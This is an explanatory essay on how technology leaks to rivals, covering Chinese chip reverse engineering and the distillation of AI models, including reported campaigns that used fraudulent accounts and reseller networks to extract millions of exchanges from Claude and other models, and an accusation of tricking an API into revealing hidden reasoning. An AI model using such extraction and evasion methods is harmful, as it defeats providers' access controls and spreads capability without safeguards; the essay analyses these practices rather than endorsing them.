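Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, used this kind of reasoning on the Kirin 9030, a phone chip designed by the Chinese company Huawei and made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Some of its wires are 32.5 nm apart, so SMIC must have needed two rounds if it used DUV light. The processor's fins, thin ridges of silicon that carry current through the transistors, fitted more than one explanation. But together with the fins in a nearby memory circuit, they pointed to lines printed 128 nm apart, with that spacing then divided by four to give 32 nm.

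Ahmad and Wagner could not tell from the cross-sections which wavelength had printed a given layer, so their conclusion that SMIC used only DUV light seems to rest partly on knowing which machines SMIC can buy. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which TechInsights sells, reconstructs SMIC's process flow and its complete set of masks, the patterned plates that serve as stencils for each layer. A rival could learn from it which steps to try, but probably not the exact settings, which a factory has to find on its own machines.

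### Soviet copies of American chips

The first Soviet clones of IBM mainframes used 155-series chips. According to the CIA's 1980 study, these had the same connections and nominal performance as Texas Instruments' 7400 series, and the early circuit diagrams were identical.

Soviet factories had trouble making the chips to that design. One transistor in the circuit tended to saturate, which made it slow to switch off. American manufacturers dealt with this by adding gold to the silicon in exactly the right places. Later Soviet versions used an extra transistor instead. Chemical analysis might have revealed the gold to someone copying the chip, but not how to keep it out of the rest of the silicon.

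The CIA judged from the extra transistor that Soviet factories were five to seven years behind American ones in placing such additives. The inference is a bit shaky, because the CIA also thought Soviet engineers might have copied the arrangement from another Western chip. But similar weaknesses appeared elsewhere. The designers of the large ES-1050 mainframe probably chose a different type of circuit because Soviet factories could not make a fast enough version of the usual one. The replacement ran extremely hot, and some of these computers barely worked for long periods after installation.

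Soviet copying kept up reasonably well while each chip held only a few circuits. It fell behind in the 1980s, when Western mainframes moved to chips with many circuits each and the Soviet equivalents did not arrive in time. Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, helps explain why. If each transistor works with probability *p*, and faults are independent, a chip with *n* transistors works with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.9999, 99 percent of chips with 100 transistors would work, but only 37 percent of chips with 10,000 and almost none with 100,000. A factory that cannot raise *p* will therefore get few working chips from a larger circuit, even if it copies the design perfectly.

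Soviet factories lagged less in memory chips, perhaps because a memory chip repeats one small circuit thousands of times, so engineers have less to copy and perfect.

### What the teardowns of Huawei's phones showed

Until late 2020 Huawei was one of the largest customers of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. American export controls then cut it off. In 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000s, and TechInsights took one apart. Features on the die identified SMIC as the manufacturer. The spacing of the gates, fins and wires was finer than in SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than in a 5 nm process, which put the chip in the 7 nm class. (These names are marketing labels and no longer correspond to the size of any part.)

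The discovery caused alarm because American sanctions aimed to hold Chinese factories at 14 nm. But James points out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm products with DUV machines. James expected SMIC's production to be slower and its yields "probably lower". TechInsights' own analyst could only guess at the yield, even with the chip in hand.

Later teardowns were as useful for correcting rumours as for finding breakthroughs. Many people thought Huawei's 2025 folding laptop had a 5 nm chip, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that the chip was made with the same 7 nm process as the one in the phone from almost two years earlier. SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared that autumn in the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that N+3 was denser than N+2 but still much less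 dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

Ahmad and Wagner compared N+3 with TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that is several generations old. N+3 fits slightly more transistors per square millimetre, 113.4 million against 107.7 million, but requires more complicated printing. The chip performs similarly to three-year-old Android flagships. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work on one watt, or 5.4 times as much work per watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's factory.

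heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats a claim that SMIC's N+2 process was a close copy of TSMC's N7. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements suggest that it was at least not a line-by-line copy. N+2 fits three wires into the space of two gates in the layer where N6, a descendant of N7, fits two. TSMC used the three-to-two arrangement in another process, N7+, whose only customer was Huawei. But Intel had used it too, so its presence in N+2 is weak evidence that SMIC copied TSMC.

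The latest teardown is of the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in September 2026. Huawei said publicly that the chip had two layers, according to TechNode (2026). The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice it open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the chip has two dies bonded face to face. One holds most of the main core's calculating circuits, and the other holds the memory they use, directly beneath them. Geekerwan identified the processes as N+3 and the older N+2, though neither company has confirmed this. Huawei had thus gained performance by arranging the chip in a new way, without using a finer process.

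Huawei's history shows how little a finished chip helps with manufacturing. Huawei designed the Kirin 9000, and TSMC made it in a 5 nm process in 2020. Huawei therefore had the complete circuit design and could examine as many of the chips as it liked, but five years later SMIC still could not match TSMC's process.

### China's prototype of an EUV machine

TSMC makes its best chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so it can print fine patterns with fewer repetitions. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, which weigh about 180 tons and cost around $250 million each. Lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus it. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* compares the mirrors' smoothness to that of an Earth whose largest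 bump is the size of a toy car.

ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. But in December 2025 Potkin reported for Reuters, in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype reportedly produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. It filled nearly an entire factory floor because the team, after failing to match the size of ASML's machine, had enlarged its own to get more power. Most of the inside information came from two anonymous people, and the Chinese government did not comment.

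The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled components from DUV and EUV machines. A camera filmed each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembled a component earned a bonus. This is reverse engineering in much the same sense as Tupolev's work on the B-29.

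The laboratory had also hired former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. A recruitment drive for chip experts abroad offered signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, went to a Shanghai institute that then filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Potkin's sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers' knowledge.

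The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and its customers first sold chips made with EUV in 2018 and 2019. At that pace, the Chinese project would not deliver commercial chips until about 2043. It should be faster, because ASML has already shown that the approach works and the team has ASML parts and former ASML staff. The mirrors are the biggest obstacle, since even ASML has only one supplier for some of them. Chips in 2030 would still come more than a decade after ASML's customers sold their first EUV chips, and a few working chips would not mean the machine was ready for mass production.

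News since then has not settled the matter. In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source and said Chinese companies had made 90 percent of its components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. Its 15 watts are far too little for commercial chipmaking, because a weak source requires long exposures and so yields few chips per hour. The experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspected the announcement was partly meant to attract funding and persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. But they were judging what China had made public, and the Shenzhen project is secret.

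China is further along with DUV. In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, was leading an effort to mass-produce immersion machines, an advanced type of DUV machine that projects light through water. According to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, the plan was to make five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025. ASML spent two decades making its machines faster and more reliable, so early buyers of the Chinese machines can expect to make fewer chips per hour, at a higher cost per chip. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the programme as moving towards "limited commercial deployment".

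### Why machines and engineers leak more than chips

A company that buys a lithography machine can make chips with it without first understanding how it works, whereas a company that buys a chip can use it to run programs. SMIC reached the 7 nm class with the kind of DUV technology that ASML was allowed to sell to China, while access to TSMC's finished chips had not been enough. A monopolist in advanced chips would therefore risk much more by selling its factory equipment than by selling its chips.

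A machine is also easier to learn from than a chip. A chip teardown destroys the chip, whereas the graduates in Shenzhen could reassemble a part and check whether it worked. When it did not, former ASML engineers could help them find out why. Their help resembled the long exchange of questions and answers that the Defense Science Board thought so effective, except that ASML had not agreed to it.

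The evidence doesn't show how much the machines and the people each contributed, because the Shenzhen team had both. Potkin's sources gave the engineers most of the credit. The trouble with the mirrors fits that view, since former ASML employees wouldn't necessarily know how Zeiss makes mirrors. Know-how also moves between Chinese factories once one has it. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to a competitor, Hua Hong.

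ASML keeps some control over the machines it sells because its engineers help install and maintain them. Like Russia's control over the Su-27's engines, this keeps customers dependent but also gives them a reason to look for another supplier. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher at the Leiden Asia Center, told Reuters that American controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography", because Chinese chipmakers no longer believe they can rely on Dutch machines. Potkin's sources said the controls had slowed China's progress for years. Both may be right, since a ban can delay a rival's chips while encouraging investment in a competing machine.

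Controlling what people know is harder. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy law limits how far the company can track them after they leave. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer over stolen trade secrets. The engineer declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continued to work in Beijing with government support.

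## Distillation: how a model's answers train a rival

In distillation, a developer trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly distill their own large models into small ones that do much the same work but cost less to run. To distill a competitor's model, a developer needs only an account with that competitor and a student model to train.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

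Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the classic version of the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to turn a slow model, or a group of models, into one small enough to serve many users. A model that labels pictures gives a probability to every possible label, and they realised that the probabilities of the wrong labels are useful too. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot, and the correct label, "BMW", doesn't contain that information.

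A good teacher is usually so sure of the right label that the other probabilities are close to zero and hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore softened them. The teacher first computes a score *z* for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T*, the "temperature", is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, as in this invented example:

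| Label | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Garbage truck | 3 | 0.67% | 20.6% |
| Carrot | −1 | 0.01% | 7.6% |

Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

loss = (1 − *a*) · *T*² · (−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ) + *a* · (−log *q*\*)

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the teacher's and the student's softened probabilities, and *q*\* is the probability the student gives the correct label at *T* = 1. The first part is smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly. The factor *T*² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. Because *a* is small, the student learns more from the teacher than from the label.

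Suppose two students both give "BMW" a softened probability of 72 percent. The first gives the truck 20 percent and the carrot 8 percent, and the second does the reverse. Training on the correct label alone wouldn't distinguish them, because *q*\* is the same for both. But the sum in the first part is 0.76 for the first student and 0.88 for the second, so training pushes the second to give the carrot a lower probability.

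Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. With the large network as its teacher, the smaller one made 74. Part of this gain may have come from better protection against overfitting, which the smaller network had lacked. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

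### What an API reveals

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The 2015 method trains the student to match all of these probabilities, but customers of a commercial API usually get only the text. A second obstacle is that different families of models divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*).

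The rival therefore trains its student to give a high probability to the text the teacher wrote:

loss = −Σ log *P*(answer | question)

where *P* is the student's probability and the sum runs over all the collected answers. Each answer is only one draw from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher in the example above could only name a label, and picked it at random according to its probabilities at *T* = 1, a rival would have to ask about the same picture some 150 times, on average, before it answered "garbage truck". Text reveals less per question than probabilities do, and the rival makes up for this by asking more questions.

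An owner could reveal much more by showing just a few probabilities. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) trained students on only the most likely 0.01 percent of the teacher's vocabulary, or about 15 of 150,000 tokens for the Qwen models they used. These students did as well on a broad exam-style test as students trained on the full vocabulary. Another family of models needed 0.1 percent.

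Developers with full access to the teacher now often use "on-policy" distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher grades every token. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of Qwen reported better results than with reinforcement learning, in about a tenth of the computing time. Publishing a model's weights therefore helps imitators more than selling its answers does, because anyone can use this method with public weights but not with an API that returns only text.

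A rival can still use text in several ways. The most obvious is to train its own model on worked examples, each with a question, the reasoning and the answer. The rival can also have its own model write answers and the commercial model grade them, then use the grades in reinforcement learning. It can record agent sessions, in which the commercial model works through a long task by running programs, reading the results and correcting its mistakes. And it can use the commercial model to clean its existing training data, for example by finding mislabelled items.

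Distillation can even work without training. *D-Skill* (2026) compares a teacher's and a student's attempts at the same tasks and turns the differences into written instructions, which the student reads before it starts work. This closed 75 to 95 percent of the gap between them on spreadsheet tasks, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles. The instructions could improve how the student planned and checked its work but could not make it calculate more deeply.

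### The "false promise" of 2023

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Many in the technology industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (weights), trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly ones posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

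The students did poorly on tests with definite answers. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students had instead learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81 percent of the time. Nearly all of that student's answers also sounded authoritative, whether or not they were right.

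This paper is the main source of the view that imitation copies style and not ability, but it also reports that imitation improved ability on one kind of task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers that resembled the factual test, its score rose from 20 to 27, which closed almost two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. They concluded that imitating ChatGPT on one kind of task was feasible, but that imitating it on everything would take either a far larger and more varied set of answers or a better starting model.

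Rivals now have both. The open models they start from are much better than those of 2023, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling a strong reasoning model takes about 4 billion tokens of data, some 27 times as much as the largest set in the 2023 experiments. The answers are also better training material, because newer models write out long reasoning first, and in mathematics and programming a developer can automatically check the results and discard the wrong ones. The 2023 finding was probably right about weak models trained on casual conversations, but it is a poor guide to what a well-equipped rival can do today.

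### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used it to produce 800,000 training samples and trained smaller open models on them, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family. The smaller models were trained only on this text, without reinforcement learning, so an outsider with the same samples could have trained them too.

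| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

AIME and MATH-500 test competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Scores on all four fall as the students get smaller. The smallest student scores 10 points below the largest on MATH-500 and 28 points below it on GPQA. Guessing on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, gives 25 percent, so the smallest student does not do much better than guessing. The science questions require a lot of knowledge as well as reasoning, and a small model can store less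 knowledge.

The students' scores depended on more than size. The 7-billion-parameter student started from a model specialised in mathematics, which inflates its results in that subject. A 70-billion-parameter student based on Meta's Llama scored 70.0 percent on AIME, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter student based on Qwen.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using reinforcement learning without a teacher, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled model of the same size. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers a likely reason. It tested which problems models could solve when given many tries at each. In its experiments, reinforcement learning did not extend the range of problems the original model could solve, but distillation gave the student new ways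 of reasoning.

### A small student of commercial models

DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, but American companies usually hide or summarise their models' reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the reasoning text that customers can get from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and compared it with the same model trained only on questions and final answers.

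| Training of the student | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The reasoning helped a great deal on the grade-school problems but very little on the harder MATH problems. A grade-school problem takes a few steps of simple arithmetic, and a student trained only on final answers has to give the result without working through them. Much of the gain there probably came from learning to write the steps down. The MATH problems also require methods that this student may not have learned.

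The strength of the teacher does not seem to have been the problem. When Allouah and colleagues used an open teacher with only 7 billion parameters, one of the R1 students above, their student scored about 57 percent on the grade-school problems and 15 percent on MATH, as well as it did with the commercial teachers. The student's size cannot be the whole explanation either, because DeepSeek's smallest student had half as many parameters as theirs and solved 84 percent of a selection of MATH problems. But DeepSeek's student had learned from 800,000 samples, while the main experiments in *The Distillation Game* used only about 5,000 training problems from each set. The experiment shows what a casual imitator with a weak model can expect, and a serious rival should do much better.

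### When a stronger teacher is too strong

A small student model sometimes learns less from a very strong teacher than from a moderately good one, an effect called the capacity gap. Researchers first noticed it in older kinds of model, and *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) is an early study of it. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) makes the same point about language models and offers a score for predicting which teacher will suit a given student.

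Kajitsuka and colleagues doubt that the effect matters so much in practice. If it were large, it would give a monopolist some protection, because a leader far enough ahead would be a poor teacher. But they found that earlier experiments on mathematics had not checked how good the students were before distillation. When they checked, most of the students had become worse, so the experiments had mainly compared how much distillation harmed them. The students had already been trained extensively, and copying another model's reasoning may have disrupted what they had learned.

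They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. When they compared a large teacher with a smaller one, distillation worked consistently on 11 of the tasks, and eight of those showed some sign of a capacity gap. Only two of ten tasks did when they compared teachers that reasoned at different lengths. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. These were mostly single runs on small tests, but they suggest that a rival should normally still choose the best teacher it can get.

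The student's size is a firmer limit. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the teacher's broad range of abilities. A rival that wants to replace the leader's model across that range, and not just imitate it for a few purposes, therefore needs the chips to train and run a large model itself.

### Students learn what the rival asks about

A rival that distils a model copies mainly the abilities its questions cover, unlike a boatbuilder who makes a mould from a competitor's hull and copies the whole shape at once. In one experiment in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters taught one with 8 billion. On the kinds of task used for training, the student reached 99.3 percent of the teacher's score. On other tasks, it scored 3.7 percent lower than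 before distillation, even though the teacher was generally better at those too.

*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) found that students of a heavily specialised teacher did very well in its speciality and badly elsewhere, much like the teacher.

Distillation also transfers facts and skills differently. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested the two separately, using one teacher with extra factual knowledge and another that could solve a more complicated type of problem. Only the skills transferred, probably because the student writes the answers in on-policy distillation, so a fact it hasn't learned never appears in the text the teacher scores. Training on the teacher's own text avoids this problem, since that text can contain the fact, but the rival has to ask a question whose answer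 includes it.

### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The teacher's attempts are a poor substitute for the student's, because the student makes its own mistakes and then has to continue from positions the teacher may never have reached. A collection of good solutions contains few examples of how to recover from those mistakes.

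The rival therefore needs its own supply of tasks, reliable ways of scoring them, simulated workplaces for agents to practise in, and a lot of computing power. Epoch AI thinks developers with little computing power will probably still have to build all this and do the training themselves, however much they distil.

Distillation can make that training much cheaper to start. If a student solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

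1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1.6 percent, so most of the computing power goes into failures from which the model learns nothing. If distillation first raises *p* to 0.1, the chance is 81 percent.

A rival with a strong enough base model can also start training it to reason without another model's answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent on AIME, close to R1's 79.8. Earlier attempts with much smaller models had failed. Cutting off a rival's access to another model's answers would therefore hurt a weak developer more than a strong one.

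### How a student can overtake its teacher

A student that only copies its teacher is unlikely to become better than it overall, but a rival can do more than copy. The simplest addition is to check the teacher's answers and discard the wrong ones. If the teacher solves 60 percent of a set of problems, the student trains only on those solutions. However, this also removes the problems the teacher couldn't solve, from which the student would have had the most to learn.

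The student may already be the more capable model. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model expert in mathematics trained a stronger one using only mathematics problems. The student's score on GPQA Diamond, the science test, rose from 38.9 to 56.5 percent, above the teacher's 51.8. The training apparently combined the teacher's way of reasoning with the student's existing knowledge.

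Other methods combine imitation with the results of the student's own attempts. *Dr. OPD* (2026) uses the success or failure of those attempts to decide which of the teacher's corrections to follow. With this method, a student with 1.7 billion parameters overtook its 4-billion-parameter teacher in mathematics, whereas plain imitation had left it well behind. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1 percent on six tests, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.8. This result is less surprising than the difference in size suggests, because the teacher uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token.

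A student model can also learn from several teachers. Hugging Face reports that Nvidia used more than ten specialist models, each trained in its own field, to teach Nemotron 3 Ultra, so that the student could be better overall than any one of them.

The researchers in these experiments had full access to the teachers, and none of the students overtook a leading commercial model. A customer with only API access can still check answers, collect them from several companies and add reinforcement learning. If one company had a monopoly, the customer would have only that company's models to learn from.

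### What passes to the student

The rival's model learns the leader's behaviour on the kinds of task the rival asked about, and sometimes a little more, as when Hinton's student recognised 3s without having been trained on any. Even on those tasks, it copies some behaviours better than others. The 2023 models trained on ChatGPT's answers became less toxic because they also learned its refusals, but *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) warns that a student can perform well and still differ from its teacher in other ways, such as bias. A rival could therefore gain much of the leader's capability but few of its safeguards.

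Distillation doesn't give the rival the teacher's weights or training method. A solution to a physics problem, for example, doesn't show which data the developer chose or how it scored the model's attempts. The rival also gets none of the chips, practice environments or experienced staff that produced the teacher.

Distillation gives a rival a model that it can run, study and train further, and that the leader cannot switch off by closing an account. But a rival that knows only how to distil will have to collect new answers each time the leader releases a better model.

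## The distillation campaigns against American models, 2024 to 2026

In early 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. DeepSeek had just released its reasoning model R1, which resembled OpenAI's o1. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert recounts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking the API into revealing o1's full reasoning, which OpenAI hid from customers.

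DeepSeek may not have needed distillation, because R1-Zero did almost as well as R1 in mathematics despite being trained without worked examples of reasoning. But R1-Zero's base model may still have absorbed text written by OpenAI's models, so its results don't rule out distillation.

Since then, American companies and agencies have accused several more Chinese developers and included figures in their accusations. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, cautions that these figures are the providers' own counts, which nobody has independently verified.

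### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there have to go through intermediaries to use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators about a larger campaign. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba allegedly generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

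The companies wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with about 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, to grade answers against a set of criteria, and to reword replies on politically sensitive subjects so that they would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had 3.4 million exchanges on programming, data analysis, images and agents that operate a computer. MiniMax had 13 million, mostly on programming by agents. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

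Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods and details attached to the requests. Some of these details led to particular DeepSeek researchers, and others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly strong evidence of who sent the requests. The requests also looked like an attempt to collect training data, because variations on the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. But Anthropic could not see what the companies did with the answers.

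The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account, no more than a busy programmer might make. According to Anthropic, one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. This hid the campaigns and must also have made them harder to count.

Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures because it supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues that people have wrongly concluded from fast Chinese progress that the limits don't work, when much of that progress came from American models. Anthropic's interest is no reason to think the counts are false, but they are weaker evidence about Chinese progress than it suggests.

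### The advisory of September 2026

In April 2026, the White House also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he conceded the copies lack the originals' full capabilities.

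Three American security agencies went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the "core" of the companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper.

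The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core. The inference is weak, because a company can collect billions of tokens and still owe most of its model's ability to its own training. The agencies may have secret evidence about the training, but they did not publish any.

The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, the model underlying R1. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1's release in January 2025. Claude 3.7 followed in February, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so none of these four can have helped to train the original R1. The advisory also dates the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before some of the listed models existed.

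DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3 during 2025, so the newer American models may have contributed to those updates. But the original R1 was the model that alarmed American companies, and the list does not include o1, the OpenAI model that R1 most resembled.

Moonshot's list is also odd, because it includes GPT-3, a 2020 model far weaker than any recent Kimi model, and GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The agencies seem to have listed every American model they found Moonshot using, whether or not distilling it could have improved Kimi much.

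They also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Anthropic shut off access worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted the model on 12 June. Access returned on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it had at most about four weeks with Fable 5. At the pace of the Alibaba campaign, it could have collected about 17 million exchanges in that time. That might have improved the last stages of training, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot almost certainly did most of the training before Fable 5 came out.

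A few of the advisory's charges concern ordinary use more than distillation. MiniMax reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and check its own software. This is also leakage, since a rival that uses the leader's model for programming may develop its own model faster, even if it never trains on that model's outputs.

### China's reply and the Chinese papers

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies for it. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry's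 response was no milder. The commerce ministry's reply does not address the fraudulent accounts, which are the main difference between these campaigns and other companies' distillation.

The ministry is right that the technique is common. Lambert calls training on other models' output perhaps the most useful method AI researchers have for improving models day to day. Distillation is also not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models without permission.

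In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements, and company and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the story, reports that distillation has spread from academic experiments into industry. Chinese companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the material. The government encourages distillation to put cheap AI into factories, but the documents contain no instruction to distil American models in particular.

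Some researchers openly described their use of American models. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several agents on a programming problem.

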